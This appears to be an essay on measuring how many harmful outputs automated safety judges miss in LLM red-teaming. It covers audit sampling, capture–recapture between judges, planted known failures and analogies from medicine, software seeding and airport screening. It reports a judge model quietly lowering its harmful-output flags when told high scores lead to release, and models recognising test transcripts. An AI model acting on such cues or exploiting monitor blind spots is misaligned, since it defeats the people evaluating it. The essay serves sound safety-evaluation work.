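Suppose a judge flags 1,000 outputs, of which 940 are truly harmful. Its recall is 99% if it missed 10 other harmful outputs, but only 50% if it missed 940. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs would report 94% precision in both cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise leaves the recall of its StrongREJECT classifier unknown.

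Researchers check the flagged outputs because there are usually fewer of them, each one supports a claim in the paper, and most of the other outputs in a typical run against a well-defended model are dull refusals. Similarly, when the definitive test for a disease, such as a biopsy, is expensive or invasive, doctors order it mainly for patients whose screening test was abnormal, so they seldom learn which of the other patients are ill.

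Medical statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive screening test get the definitive test, a study will overestimate sensitivity (recall) and underestimate specificity. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies, and another that found 26% of 145 studies had it without their authors noticing.

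*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.

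But the doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones. The scan's sensitivity is then 67 out of 117, or 57%. Its specificity rises from 58% to 91%, so the uncorrected figures would have led the doctors to trust the wrong result.

### Reading a sample of the outputs that the judge passed

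A red team can make the same correction if people read some of the unflagged outputs:

estimated misses = unflagged outputs × share of the sample that is harmful

estimated recall = confirmed failures / (confirmed failures + estimated misses)

Suppose a run yields 10,000 outputs. The judge flags 100, and people read them all and confirm 80 as harmful. They then read a random 300 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs and find 3 harmful ones. At that rate, the unflagged outputs contain about 99 failures (9,900 × 3/300), and the judge's recall is 80 / (80 + 99), or about 45%. The estimated true failure rate is 1.8%, compared with the 1.0% that the judge flagged and the 0.8% that people confirmed among those flags.

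This estimate is rough because it depends on only three harmful outputs. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which means 20 to 286 misses and a recall of roughly 22% to 80%. One more harmful output in the sample would lower the estimate to 38%, and one fewer would raise it to 55%.

Finding no harmful outputs in the sample would not prove that the judge's recall is perfect. By the usual 95% upper bound, the unflagged outputs could still contain about 98 misses, so the team could claim only that recall is at least about 45%. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test that made this error. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its sample contained no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

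Reading more outputs narrows the interval slowly. If the team read 3,000 unflagged outputs and found 30 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 45%, with an interval of about 36% to 54%. At two minutes per output, the larger sample would take 100 hours instead of 10. The team can avoid this shortage of misses by planting known failures among the outputs, which the next section covers.

The reader's errors also affect the estimate a lot. Someone who wrongly marks 1% of harmless outputs as harmful would find about three "misses" in a sample of 300 even if the judge had missed nothing. Each of these mistakes would add 33 misses to the estimate, so a second person should check every output the first reader marks as harmful. A reader who overlooks failures among hundreds of refusals makes the estimate too low, and rechecking the outputs marked as harmful won't reveal those failures.

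### Reading more where a miss is likely

A team can often guess where the misses are. Many judges return a score, and an output just below the cutoff is more likely to be a miss than one that scored zero. An output that a second judge flagged is also worth reading.

Suppose 500 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs are doubtful in one of these ways. The team reads 100 of them and finds 12 harmful. It also reads 200 of the remaining 9,400 and finds 1 harmful. Pooling the samples would give 13 harmful outputs in 300, which implies 429 misses and a recall of 16%. This recall estimate is far too low because the team deliberately read a larger share of the outputs most likely to be harmful.

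To correct for this, the team weights each sampled output by the number of outputs it represents. Each doubtful output represents 5 (500/100), and each of the others represents 47 (9,400/200). The estimate is then 12 × 5 + 1 × 47, or 107 misses, and the estimated recall is 43%.

The gain in precision depends on how many misses are in the large group that looked safe. With the numbers above, reading 300 outputs this way is about as informative as reading 430 at random. If only 9 of the misses were in the large group instead of 47, it would be about as informative as reading 1,000 at random. But a judge can also score a harmful output as clearly safe. For example, a classifier with no category for misinformation may give a fake news story the lowest possible score. If the second judge also lacks that category, the story will end up in the large group, where a team that reads only doubtful outputs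 will never find it.

Reviewers have to choose outputs at random within each group. The method that Cronin and Vickers tested assumes that only the test result affected who received a biopsy. If reviewers pick whatever catches their eye in the log, they may well find misses, but nobody can calculate how many outputs each miss represents.

### Estimating misses from the overlap between two judges

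Ecologists use a method called *capture–recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained half of the fish in the lake. A red team can use the same method with two judges in place of the two catches.

Suppose people have checked every output that either judge flagged and thrown out the false alarms. Judge A caught 60 real failures, judge B caught 50, and 30 of these are the same outputs. A therefore caught 30 of B's 50, or 60%. If the judges' errors are independent, A should have caught 60% of all the failures too, so there must be about 100:

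estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the judges caught 80 different failures, which leaves about 20 that both missed. This method takes much less work than an audit because nobody has to read the outputs that both judges passed. It also works for human graders. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, one person flagged 161 responses, the other flagged 103, and they agreed on 93. If every flag was right, both people missed about 7 more failures among the 879 responses they passed.

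The estimate's weakness is that it assumes the judges detect failures independently. Suppose the run also contained 100 fake news stories and neither judge had a category for misinformation. The judges would still catch 60 and 50 failures, with 30 in common, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 200. A's estimated recall would be 60%, twice its true recall of 30%.

This can happen even if the judges don't share a complete blind spot. Each run in the table has 200 harmful outputs, and half are easier to recognise than the others. Within each half, the judges' errors are independent.

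| Share each judge catches (easier half, harder half) | Caught by each judge | Caught by both | Estimated total | Estimated recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 100 | 50 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 70%, 30% | 100 | 58 | 172 | 58% | 50% |
| 80%, 20% | 100 | 68 | 147 | 68% | 50% |
| 90%, 10% | 100 | 82 | 122 | 82% | 50% |

When two judges tend to miss the same failures, they also tend to catch the same ones, and this overlap makes both look better than they are. Hossain and colleagues found strongly correlated errors among frontier models, so a capture–recapture estimate from two such models will probably undercount the misses.

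Two judges with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one mostly catches malware and the other mostly catches hate speech, they will flag few of the same failures, and the formula will overestimate the misses. The best check on either problem is to review a random sample of the outputs that both judges passed. If capture–recapture gives an estimate of 20 joint misses and the sample gives 120, the judges probably miss the same kinds of failure, and the harmful outputs in the sample may show which kinds.

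### Both errors in the same 200 outputs

Mei and colleagues were mainly concerned with false alarms, but they also ran a check that could reveal misses. Human experts read 200 randomly chosen outputs, whether or not a judge had flagged them. The judges' error counts imply that 90 were harmful, a true failure rate of 45%.

| Judge | Misses (of 90) | False alarms (of 110) | Reported rate | Rate without false alarms |
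|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 50 | 55 | 47.5% | 20% |
| HarmBench classifier | 20 | 40 | 55% | 35% |
| BabyBLUE | 22 | 11 | 39.5% | 34% |

The keyword rule was wrong about more than half of the outputs, but its reported rate was close to the true one because its false alarms and misses almost cancelled out. The HarmBench classifier overstated the rate by 10 percentage points, and BabyBLUE understated it by 5.5. If reviewers had read only the flagged outputs and discarded the false alarms, all three judges would have given a rate well below 45%.

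BabyBLUE's extra checks apply only to outputs that the HarmBench classifier has flagged, so they can't recover any of the classifier's 20 misses. Judging by the counts, they appear to have removed 29 false alarms and 2 real failures. This is a good trade for someone checking whether an attack really works, but it doesn't help a developer worried about missed failures.

The sample is small, and half of it came from BabyBLUE's own dataset, so the exact error rates may not hold elsewhere. Even if they did, BabyBLUE would overstate the failure rate for a safer model rather than understate it, as would the judge that Timm and colleagues used. If a model truly failed on 10% of attempts, BabyBLUE would report about 17%.

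## How can recall be estimated by planting known failures?

Reading unflagged outputs turns up few misses from which to measure recall. A red team can instead plant outputs it already knows are harmful among those the judge grades, so it can identify misses without searching for them. If it plants 50 and the judge flags 40, the judge's recall on planted failures is 80%.

### From a written criterion to a recall figure

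The team first defines its success criterion, because the criterion determines what counts as a known failure. It then collects outputs that seem to meet the criterion, along with the requests that led to them, since most judges read both.

Experts who haven't seen the judge's verdicts confirm that each planted output is harmful. If 5 of 50 planted outputs are harmless, a perfect judge will pass those 5 and appear to have a recall of 90%. Outputs the experts disagree on are best kept in a separate set, because a judge may do much worse on them than on the clear cases.

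Next, the team matches the planted outputs to ordinary ones in length, format and source (the model that wrote them and the attack that elicited them). If the tested model writes about 300 words with headings and the planted failures are 1,500 words of plain text, a human grader will soon learn to recognise the planted ones. A language model that grades one output per call can't compare outputs this way, but it may still detect harm more easily in a long answer than in a short one.

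The planted outputs go into the run at random positions, and the graders don't know which outputs are planted or how many there are. They should enter where the tested model's own responses come out. Any length limit, format check or release gate will then apply to them too, so the test also detects harmful text that never reached the judge and verdicts that had no effect. A single planted conversation with an unsafe order could have exposed the disconnected gate in the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied.

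Once every output has a verdict, someone with the key separates the planted outputs from the rest and calculates recall for each type of harm and each type of attack. The team must then remove the planted outputs before calculating the attack-success rate. Otherwise, 40 flagged plants among 1,050 outputs would give a rate of 3.8% even if the model never failed.

### Where the known failures come from

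Failures that people confirmed in earlier rounds are the most realistic source of planted failures. They came from real attacks on the tested model or one of its predecessors, so their style and format match real outputs. They are especially useful for checking whether a new version of a judge misses failures that the old one caught. But if the judge being tested is also the one that first flagged them, its recall on them will be close to 100%, whatever it misses elsewhere. Failures that people found by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs don't have this problem, though a team will usually have only a handful of them.

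A model known to comply with harmful requests, such as one without safety training, can supply hundreds of outputs on almost any subject. These outputs test whether a judge recognises plainly stated harmful content. They are less useful for testing whether it recognises harm in the half-refusals, disclaimers and partial answers that a well-defended model tends to produce. They also need checking, since a model that complies can still give a useless answer.

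Kaur recommends a *positive control*, which means running the whole red-team procedure against a model known to have the dangerous capability. The measured success rate depends on both the strength of the attacks and the judge's recall. If the judge marks 60% of attempts as successful and experts find that 75% were, the judge's recall is at most 80%, and exactly 80% if it raised no false alarms. Without the experts' review, a low rate could mean either that the attacks were weak or that the judge missed many successes.

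Experts can also write failures by hand. This is the only way to test for a harm that no model has yet produced, and it lets a team place examples exactly where a rubric seems to lack detail. It is slow, and the examples are limited to what the writers could imagine. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of automated grading in an educational AI product, describes a pool of 570 severe failures that analysts built to test their judges. The analysts produced most of these failures by prompting language models to fail in particular ways. For the categories most critical to safety, and wherever commercial models refused, they wrote the responses by hand with help from an older open model, WizardLM. They have not released the full list of failure types because some of the material is sensitive. A red team that plants working weapon instructions would face a more serious version of the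 same problem.

Finally, a team can edit a real transcript so that it contains a failure. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, did this for *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). It used real sessions in which AI agents wrote code, some from its own collection and some from a public dataset. An editing agent inserted one failure into each, chosen from five kinds: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unauthorised deletions and broader security faults. A filter then removed implausible transcripts, such as those in which a tool returned a result that no one had requested. This left 2,904 transcripts.

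Each transcript also needed a severity label from 1 to 10. The editing agent often couldn't match its target severity exactly, so several models scored, reviewed and corrected each transcript with full knowledge of the inserted failure. Apollo Research revised this process until the labels matched the researchers' intuitions in 99 of 100 hand-reviewed cases. That figure is probably slightly inflated, because the revisions stopped once agreement was high. Apollo Research says the most important caveat is that language models produced the labels used to evaluate language models.

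Editing keeps the length, clutter and false starts of real work, which are hard to invent. It works less well for extreme failures, which may be the cases that matter most to a red team. Only 45 of the 2,904 transcripts had the top severity, because it is hard to insert a catastrophe believably into an ordinary coding session.

### Grading the same output without the failure

A judge may flag a planted output for reasons unrelated to the failure in it, which can make its measured recall misleading. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted faults into the runs of an AI agent and kept the clean original of each run. One judge saw only the outcome, and for 200 of the faults, the text it received was identical to that of the clean run. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type. It had detected none of them, and its measured recall depended on which scenarios the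 faults were in. Another judge, which used the same model but read every step, flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 clean runs.

The remedy is to give each planted failure a harmless twin and to compare the two verdicts:

discrimination = share of planted failures flagged − share of harmless twins flagged

The expected difference was zero for the judge that saw only the outcome. In red teaming, the twin of a fake news story might be a true story of the same length on the same subject. A judge that flags 80% of the fake stories and 75% of the true ones is mostly reacting to the subject.

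*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, applies a stricter rule, crediting a judge only if it flags the altered step and passes the same step unaltered. If a judge flags 40 of 50 planted failures but also flags the unaltered versions of 10 of those 40, it scores 30 out of 50. *EngTrace* planted a defect in each of 120 clean responses because its labelled data contained almost no conceptual errors behind correct answers. Half of the defects were one-digit slips in a calculation, and half misstated a rule or formula. *EngTrace* verified them without using the checker under test.

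Plain recall is still used in the bound on a clean result, because a flagged failure counts as caught whatever prompted the flag. The twins help a team decide whether that recall is likely to hold in another run with different subjects and attacks. Edited transcripts have an advantage here because the unedited original can serve as the twin if experts have confirmed that it is harmless.

### How many failures to plant

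If a judge catches 40 of 50 planted failures, its measured recall is 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.67 to 0.89. The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted failures if measured recall stays at 0.80. The last column applies the lower end of each interval to a clean run of 1,000 outputs.

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval for recall | Bound on the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
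| 10 | 8 | 0.49 to 0.94 | 0.61% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.51% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.45% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.42% |
| 200 | 160 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.40% |
| 500 | 400 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.39% |

With no flags in 1,000 outputs, the 95% upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.30%. Dividing by the measured recall of 0.80 gives an upper bound of 0.37% on the failure rate, but recall could plausibly be as low as 0.67, which raises the bound to 0.45%.

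The 0.45% bound on the true failure rate has less than 95% confidence because either of the two estimates behind it could be wrong. There is up to a 5% risk that the flagged rate is above 0.30%, and about a 2.5% risk that recall is below 0.67, since a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Together these risks could reach 7.5%, so the joint confidence is about 92.5%. A team that wants 95% overall can allow a 2.5% risk for each estimate, which raises the bound on the flagged rate to 0.37% and the bound on the true failure rate to 0.55%.

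Planting more than about 100 failures lowers this bound only slightly. Going from 50 to 500 lowers it from 0.45% to 0.39%, while keeping 50 and doubling the clean run to 2,000 outputs lowers it to 0.22%. The extra planted failures are more useful for measuring recall separately for each kind of harm.

Some teams may want to show that a judge's recall is high enough instead of estimating it. To claim with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.95, the judge must catch all 59 of 59 planted failures. A judge whose recall was exactly 0.95 would do this with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the judge misses one, it must catch 92 out of 93 to support the same claim.

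Good judges often fail this standard. One with a true recall of 0.98 would catch all 59 planted failures only about 30% of the time. The team has to set the number of planted failures in advance. If it responds to a single miss by planting 34 more, for a total of 93, the guarantee no longer holds, because a judge with a recall of 0.95 would then have a 7.5% chance of passing.

All of these figures assume that the planted failures are independent. If a team makes 50 by writing five variants of each of ten outputs, the judge will tend to catch or miss all five variants of an output together. The survey correction that Kaur applied to prompts also applies here. With a correlation of 0.5 among variants of the same output, the 50 failures provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

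### What a pooled figure can hide

A judge can catch most planted failures and still miss every one of a particular kind. Suppose the 50 planted failures consist of ten each of malware, fraud, harassment, weapon instructions and fake news. One judge catches eight of the ten in each category, while another catches everything except the fake news. Both have a recall of 0.80, with the same interval of 0.67 to 0.89, but when the second judge flags nothing, that is no evidence that fake news is absent.

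The two judges have the same pooled recall, and planting more failures in the same proportions would only make that figure more precise. Breaking recall down by type shows the difference, even with ten planted failures of each type. If a judge catches none of the ten fake news failures, the upper end of the 95% interval for its recall on that type is about 28%, which is low enough for the team to conclude that something is wrong with how fake news is judged.

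But ten of each is too few to show that the other categories are fine. Catching ten out of ten is compatible with a recall as low as 0.72. To claim a recall of at least 0.95 for each of the five types, the team needs 59 planted failures per type, or 295 in all. For 95% confidence that all five claims hold together, it needs 90 per type, or 450 in all.

A team needs many more planted failures if it measures recall by type of attack as well as type of harm. Five types of harm and six types of attack make 30 combinations, so planting ten failures in each would take 300. A smaller plan is to plant a few in every combination, then plant more wherever none were caught. The second set must contain new failures, because some combinations will have looked bad in the first set by chance.

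### Seeded bugs in software

Programmers have planted faults for half a century. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, suggested in 1972 that a team could estimate how many bugs remained in a program by adding some of its own before testing. Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, a technical report for the US Navy, sets out the method. If testers are equally likely to find a seeded bug and a natural one, the two kinds should turn up in proportion to their numbers, so

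estimated natural bugs = seeded bugs × natural bugs found / seeded bugs found

In his example, a team seeds 100 bugs. Testing then finds 15, of which 10 are seeded and 5 are natural. The estimate is 100 × 5 / 10, or 50 natural bugs, of which 45 are still in the program. If only 5 of the 15 had been seeded, the estimate would have been 200.

A red team can estimate the total number of real failures by dividing the number of confirmed real failures by the judge's recall on planted ones. If the judge catches 40 of 50 planted failures, its recall is 80%. If it also catches 12 real failures, the estimated total is 12 / 0.8, or 15, which suggests it missed three.

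When the judge finds no real failures, the estimator returns zero, whether the judge caught 49 of the 50 planted failures or only one. The team therefore learns nothing from the estimate beyond the clean result itself, and needs the upper bound instead.

Mills had an answer of his own. The team asserts that the program has at most *k* natural bugs, seeds *n* more, and keeps testing until it has found every seeded one. If more than *k* natural bugs have turned up by then, the assertion is false. Otherwise the confidence in it is

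n / (n + k + 1)

This follows from the order in which testers find the bugs. If there were really *k* + 1 natural bugs, the last bug found would be a seeded one with probability *n* / (*n* + *k* + 1), and by then the testers would have found enough natural bugs to refute the assertion. To assert with 95% confidence that there are no natural bugs, a team must seed 19 bugs and find all of them.

A judge grades each output once, so it can't keep testing until it has found everything. But if it returns scores, a team could copy the procedure by lowering the cutoff until all 19 planted failures are flagged, then having people read every real output above that cutoff. If none is harmful, the team can assert with 95% confidence that the run contains no failures, assuming real failures score about as high as planted ones. People may have to read many outputs, because one planted failure with a very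 low score would force the cutoff down to where most of the harmless outputs are.

The method's weak point from the start was its assumption that testers find planted and real bugs equally easily. Richards calls meeting this assumption a nontrivial problem, because nobody knows what the undiscovered bugs are like. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, adds that if testers can in practice find only the easier bugs, the estimate covers only those.

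The same report treats seeding as a variant of capture–recapture and uses an example to show how imprecise the estimate can be when the counts are small. A program has 80 natural bugs and 20 seeded ones, and a tester finds 25 in all. If 5 of the 25 are seeded, the estimate of natural bugs is exactly 80. With 6 it falls to 63, and with 4 it rises to 105.

### Projected threats in airport baggage

The best evidence on planting in routine work comes from airports, where real bombs are so rare that a screener could miss every one without anyone knowing. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing threat image projection, a system that shows screeners fictional guns and other weapons throughout their shift and records their responses. The agency hoped the system would make screeners more diligent.

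In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied four years of records from a European airport. The screening system added a fictional threat to the X-ray images of 2.9% of the bags. Screeners who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fictional. If it was, they had to examine the same bag again without it. A red team that plants failures in real transcripts needs the same rule, because the original transcript may contain a failure of its own.

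The records cover about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of these items in the tests that the researchers analysed. Screeners whose hit rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Performance on planted threats therefore gives some indication of performance on real ones, although an earlier study by other researchers had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

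Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' hit rates that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison, took about 100 projected threat images per screener. At a planting rate of 2.9%, a screener would see that many in about 3,400 bags. A red team comparing human graders would need to give each one a similar number of items or plant failures at a much higher rate, which would make failures seem more common to the graders.

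The images also became less informative over time. In the first six months, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last six months it took 189. Average hit rates had risen above 90%, so the screeners' scores were bunched near the top. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images before the average hit rate reaches 90%. A red team that reuses its planted failures could have the same problem, particularly if somebody adjusts the judge's prompt after seeing which ones it missed.

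Planted failures also need to resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports realism ratings for X-ray images with digitally inserted threats. About a third of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. The share was 8% for threats inside a piece of baggage and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray, where nothing covers the inserted object. A harmful passage inserted into a one-line refusal would probably look just as odd.

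Some systems avoid the problem by showing a recorded image of a whole bag that contained a threat. They can also insert harmless bags to measure false alarms. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find, with attention to each image's difficulty. Buser and colleagues report that the study got reliable scores for checked baggage, where the airport used whole images, but not for cabin baggage, where it used projections. High hit rates in the cabin data may also explain the difference.

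Because projected threats appear throughout a shift, they can show when performance drops. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. Planted failures spread over a long grading job could reveal the same decline in a human grader. They could also reveal a sudden change in an automated judge if its provider replaces the model without notice.

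### Use in red teaming so far

A limited search found no red-team programme that plants known failures among the outputs it grades and publishes the resulting recall. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability, but that almost none publish how often their procedure succeeds against these models. Much of the material for a planted set therefore already exists.

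The closest working example is *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, which tests judges of an educational product rather than attacks on a model. After calibration, judges from all three model families caught all 570 failures in the test pool. The usual calculation puts their recall at 99.5% or higher, with 95% confidence. But the analysts wrote the cases to be unambiguous, so the figure applies to failures that nobody could reasonably dispute. If they also used these cases to calibrate the judges, the perfect score is partly a result of that calibration.

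## When does recall on planted failures overstate recall on real ones?

Recall on planted failures carries over to real ones only if both are equally easy for the judge to catch. Planted failures may be easier because somebody had to recognise or invent them first, because they contain traces of how the team made them, or because they come from an older model or attack. Mistakes in preparing them can also make the measured recall too high or too low.

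### Failures that nobody has recognised

A team can't plant a failure that every judge and reader has missed. Those outputs remain in old logs, labelled safe.

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the failures that people readily recognise and 10% of the rest. If all the planted failures are readily recognisable, measured recall is 0.9. If only half of real failures are, true recall is 0.5. The table shows how this affects a run of 1,000 outputs in which the judge flags no failures. In every row, the team would report an upper bound of 0.33% on the failure rate.

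| Share of real failures that are hard to recognise | True recall | Correct bound on the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.33% |
| 25% | 0.7 | 0.43% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.60% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 1.0% |

Nothing in the planted results shows which row applies.

The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from other kinds of reviewing. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 language models review code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had one version with a real bug, mostly written by another language model, and one with an artificial bug made by a single small edit. The reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the artificial bug in 9 of 504. The miss rate on artificial bugs was thus about a third of the rate on real ones. But recall was high on both (94% on real bugs and 98% on artificial ones), so using the artificial figure in place of the real one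 would barely change the bound on a clean run.

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap when testing automated reviewers of scientific papers. The best system caught more than 70% of the contradictions planted in papers' main claims. On real errors from withdrawn papers, it caught 16% if its criticism had to match the stated reason for withdrawal exactly, and 26% if a similar concern counted. Some of the gap has other causes. The planted errors were in machine-learning papers, while the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some authors gave vague reasons for withdrawing.

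*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on overtly harmful responses from published datasets and on subtler ones that a model wrote for the study. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 96.0% of the overt responses and 38.7% of the subtle ones, while DeepSeek-V3 flagged 86.7% and 38.7%. The subtle responses were deliberately ambiguous, so a judge could reasonably pass some of them. Still, a team that took its planted failures from published datasets would learn little about how either model handles subtle ones.

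The remedy is to collect failures by methods that don't rely on a judge, such as reading random outputs, following up users' complaints or running the code a model wrote. Mahmud's real bugs came from simulating the hardware, so no reviewer had to notice them first. Recording how the team found each failure also helps. If a judge catches 95% of the failures that a classifier first flagged but only 60% of those found by random reading, the 60% is probably the better guide to its overall recall.

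### Planted failures that are not failures

Sometimes a planted output doesn't contain the failure it is supposed to. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes how an error of this kind produced a convincing false result. Ballı was testing whether language models could pick the factual answer from a pair in Turkish and in English. For the Turkish pairs, the model DeepSeek wrote the answers, including the wrong ones. A judge called GLM scored 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 in English, a gap of 32 points. (The paper calls this score accuracy, though its methods section defines it as how often two differently labelled versions of a question get the same answer.)

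The gap seemed reliable because it first appeared with 50 pairs and remained with 500. Based on GLM's technical reports, a plausible cause was that its developers had paid little attention to languages other than Chinese and English. In a controlled swap, Ballı then replaced DeepSeek with Gemini as the writer of the Turkish answers. GLM scored 1.00 on Gemini's pairs and 0.61 on DeepSeek's, which looked like a real interaction between the writer and the judge.

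Then Ballı read some of DeepSeek's wrong answers and found that none were proper answers. The paper classes 81.0% as conversational openings that broke off after a few words, 12.2% as copies of the factual answer and the rest as fragments. The program had applied the same five-token limit to the judges' one-letter verdicts and to DeepSeek's answers. Gemini's answers came through separate code without that limit, so the swap had appeared to confirm the effect. With a 300-token limit, 98.8% of DeepSeek's wrong answers were valid and GLM's score rose to 1.00.

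Repeating the test and enlarging the sample could not reveal the fault, because every new pair had it too. A similar fault in a planted set would usually make recall look too low. If a length limit removes the harmful part from 10 of 50 planted failures, and the judge catches 36 of the 40 intact ones and none of the broken ones, its measured recall is 72% instead of 90%. But some judges react to the request or to odd-looking text, so they may flag the broken failures too, which can make recall look too high. If a judge catches only 20 of the 40 intact failures but flags all 10 broken ones, its measured recall is 60% instead of 50%.

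When a judge is good, a few faulty items can make up a large share of its apparent misses. Six of Mahmud's original 120 "buggy" designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses. They also made most reviewers seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source, until Mahmud removed three faulty items.

Such faults are easier to find in items made with a fixed edit, such as replacing the first number in a sentence, because a program can apply the edit to the original again and check that the results match. When a model writes a wrong answer from scratch, there is no expected text to compare it with, so somebody has to read the answer to tell whether it is broken or just short.

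Ballı demonstrated this with 50 Turkish sentences. A program was supposed to change the first number in each, but Ballı made it silently skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 unchanged sentences and all 30 changed ones, without anyone reading them. This was a simple test of one type of fault, and a comparison can show that the text was changed but not that the change made it harmful.

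Even deliberate edits often fail to create the intended flaw. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried to remove all trace of a chosen fact from medical notes, to test whether judges notice omissions. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. A red team that plants dangerous advice by deleting a safety warning could easily leave a second warning in place.

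For generated items, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 from each combination of model, language and prompt. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item, but if 10% are faulty, it takes 44. Ballı also recommends fixing or excluding any group in which more than a single-digit percentage of items are broken. Since experts will already have confirmed the planted failures, reading a sample is most useful after the items have passed through the test software. For example, a length limit that cuts off only the planted outputs could make the judge miss them for a reason that doesn't affect real failures.

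The judge's scores may not reveal the problem. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested judges of a dental-hygiene chatbot. One judge, Granite-4.2-30B, gave 35 responses that had been cut short almost the same average correctness score as 365 that had not.

### Failures that look planted

A judge may catch planted failures more often than real ones because something reveals that they were planted. Direct evidence that language-model judges notice such clues is lacking, but some evidence suggests they could. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

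Every output in a red-team run comes from a test, so the ability to recognize tests would not by itself separate planted outputs from the others, but traces of the model that wrote them might. Six models judged real-use transcripts from one another, and all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Differences between model families persisted even after the researchers replaced up to nine of the final messages. If a team takes its planted failures from a different model, such traces could therefore help a judge tell them from the other outputs.

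Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, but did not test whether recognition changes a verdict. Gupta and colleagues show that context can change a verdict. When they added a sentence stating that high scores would lead to the tested model's release, DeepSeek-R1-32B's flag rate on the subtle responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Its written reasoning never mentioned the consequences in any of the 4,560 judgements made with such sentences. So reading a judge's reasons is a poor way to check whether it has recognised planted outputs, though in this study the judge was given the context rather than having to infer it.

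A better check is to take harmless outputs from both the source of the planted failures and the tested model, then have a separate model sort them by origin. If it does much better than chance, the planted outputs have features that reveal their origin. The team can also compare the judge's false-alarm rates on the two sets. A judge that flags 12% of the harmless outputs from the planted source but only 2% of those from the tested model, on the same subjects, is probably reacting to style.

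Requiring the judge to name the failure it found also helps. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. A red team could report both figures for its planted failures.

Judges may also have seen published examples in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in classifiers' performance on new prompts from outside public benchmarks, and suggests that their training data may have included benchmark prompts. The new prompts could also have been harder, and the study tested classifiers on prompts rather than outputs. Even so, a team should prefer unpublished failures and keep them private.

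### Estimates that go out of date

A recall figure describes one judge on failures from particular models and attacks. A new target model or attack can make an old figure useless even if the judge hasn't changed, as the HarmBench classifier's results on different sets of outputs showed. Similarly, none of the score cutoffs that Fox and colleagues set on their constructed medical notes carried over to notes from commercial products.

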